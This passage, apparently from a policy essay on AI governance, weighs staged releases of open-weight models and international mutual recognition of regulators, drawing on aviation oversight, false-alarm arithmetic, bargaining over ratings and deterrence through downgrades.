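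Opening a model in stages gives regulators time and new evidence. Thinking Machines proposes giving defenders early access so that they can fix weaknesses, then letting vetted groups fine-tune the model on hosted servers. Monitored public use could reveal how people try to misuse the model. The company has a commercial interest in this approach because it runs a fine-tuning service, Tinker, but the reasoning is sound. Hosted fine-tuning allows more misuse than ordinary access but less than published weights, because the provider can still watch users and cut them off. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) quotes a technical developer who suggested a similar order, with research papers first, hosted access next and weights last.

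The waiting period is useful only if bad news can extend it. On the day it launched Kimi, before the public had used the model, Moonshot promised to release the weights by a fixed date. Z.ai let its announced date for GLM-5.3 pass. It first limited the model to trusted partners, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI said they knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before (ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)). The delay itself is documented, but Concordia isn't a neutral judge because it later wrote its risk framework with Z.ai.

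Even a long hosted period could miss the most serious misuse. Someone who is planning a cyberattack and knows the weights will be published has little reason to try it on a server the developer is watching. Seeing no serious misuse for a few weeks would therefore be weak evidence that publication is safe. Thinking Machines also leaves open what evidence should allow or stop a model's move to the next stage.

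The delay matters most to users who can't use a hosted model, such as hospitals that must keep their records on their own computers and people without reliable internet. Some safety researchers also need the weights, because they study what happens inside a model. A university that can afford to train a small model may not be able to afford to host it for thousands of outside users, but an exemption for models well below the frontier would avoid most of that expense.

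### What if the home country allows publication anyway?

All five designs depend on the developer's home country. In aviation, a country controls its airports, so it can keep out a foreign airline even if the airline's government disagrees. No country has that control over model weights on the internet. If a developer's government leaves the agreement or never joins it, the developer can publish legally, and people everywhere can download the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 both came from China, and an agreement among Western regulators would not have stopped either release.

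Other countries would still have some influence. Most large developers want foreign customers for their hosted services, and governments could restrict those services if a developer published weights without a recognised approval. They could also withhold specialised chips, as the proposal for an International AI Organization suggests. Large sharing sites might refuse to host the model. These measures would penalise the release and might slow the model's spread, but a government that wanted the release badly enough could accept the penalties.

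Developers can also influence what happens after publication, but only among users who obey the law. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review if an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion wants to offer the model as a service to others. Cloud companies will probably comply, but the licence won't stop criminal groups.

Only an agreement that includes the countries with the leading open-weight developers would fully solve this problem. Current cooperation is far from that. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a British–American agreement under which the two countries' AI safety institutes would share information, exchange staff and jointly test at least one model that the public could already use. The test would have built trust between the testers, but it could not have delayed the model's release.

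*Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) proposes agreements under which AI systems certified in one region could operate in another. That would at least give a government something to lose if other countries stopped trusting its regulator. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries on their AI governance and, in one category, gives its top mark only to those with mutual recognition, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. These are sensible goals, but a developer in a country outside such an agreement could still publish its model's weights.

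### Would false alarms delay useful models?

Foreign regulators' objections to releases would probably often be mistaken. Suppose regulators approve 100 open-weight releases, five of which a sound regulator would have refused. If foreign regulators object to four of those five and to one in ten of the other 95, they would make about 13 or 14 objections, and roughly 70% of them would be mistaken.

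These delays would also postpone the benefits of open models. Companies can use open models to search their own systems for security flaws without sending the code to a supplier, and local developers can adapt the models to languages that large companies neglect. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that such benefits may outweigh the added risk of publishing weights. *Beyond the Binary* observes that open models catch up with closed ones in a few months, so a two-month delay could take up much of the time a new model spends near the frontier.

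One argument for waiting is that a mistaken approval can't be reversed, while a mistaken objection delays the release by some weeks or months. Waiting also does less harm if the standstill runs while the model is already available on the developer's servers, because most users lose nothing. This is a good reason to run the two designs at the same time instead of one after the other.

A harder disagreement is about what counts as added risk. Thinking Machines published Inkling partly because models at least as capable in dangerous areas were already available to download. That is a fair argument for a single release, since holding back one more similar model would protect hardly anyone. However, Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can add up even when each release looks acceptable. If every model is 5% more dangerous than the last, ten releases raise the danger by 63%. Regulators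 could address this by comparing each model with a fixed baseline as well as with the latest open model.

### Would governments bargain over ratings?

A good rating would be valuable, so governments would have an incentive to bargain with ratings. A country might offer to stop objecting to a rival's models in return for lower tariffs, or threaten a downgrade during a dispute over chips. The risk is greater than in aviation because so few countries have leading AI developers, and they already compete over the technology. A standstill would give each country a regular opportunity to delay a competitor.

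Rules could make this harder. An objection could lapse after two weeks unless a regulator from a country without a competing developer supported it. The rules could also require objectors to publish their reasons, except for details that would help someone build a weapon. Expiring recognition also helps, because a government can't bargain by threatening to start a review if everyone's review is already scheduled.

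None of this would stop a powerful country from using its influence privately. But governments can already block or delay AI models without any international rules, as the American export controls of June 2026 showed. A scheme with published reasons and deadlines might at least make such abuse easier to see.

### Could the threat of a downgrade be enough?

A downgrade can do some good before it takes effect. Mexico promised its aviation regulator more money within a week of the news that the FAA had found 21 faults. If AI regulators responded the same way, judging the scheme only by how quickly it removed recognition would underestimate it.

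A credible threat of a downgrade lowers *q*, the chance of a bad approval, instead of *L*, the lag. If it halves *q* from 5% to 2.5%, the chance of at least one bad release over an 18-month lag falls from 37% to about 20%. Cutting the lag to nine months would have almost the same effect. Governments should therefore care about deterrence as much as speed, especially since a government can start fixing its regulator without waiting for an international decision.

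But the threat of a downgrade can also lead a government to hide its regulator's problems or a developer to publish sooner. Repairs also take time. Mexico could improve its oversight while the same airlines kept flying, and each improvement made later flights safer. An AI regulator that hires better testers after a model's weights are published can't use them to stop that release.
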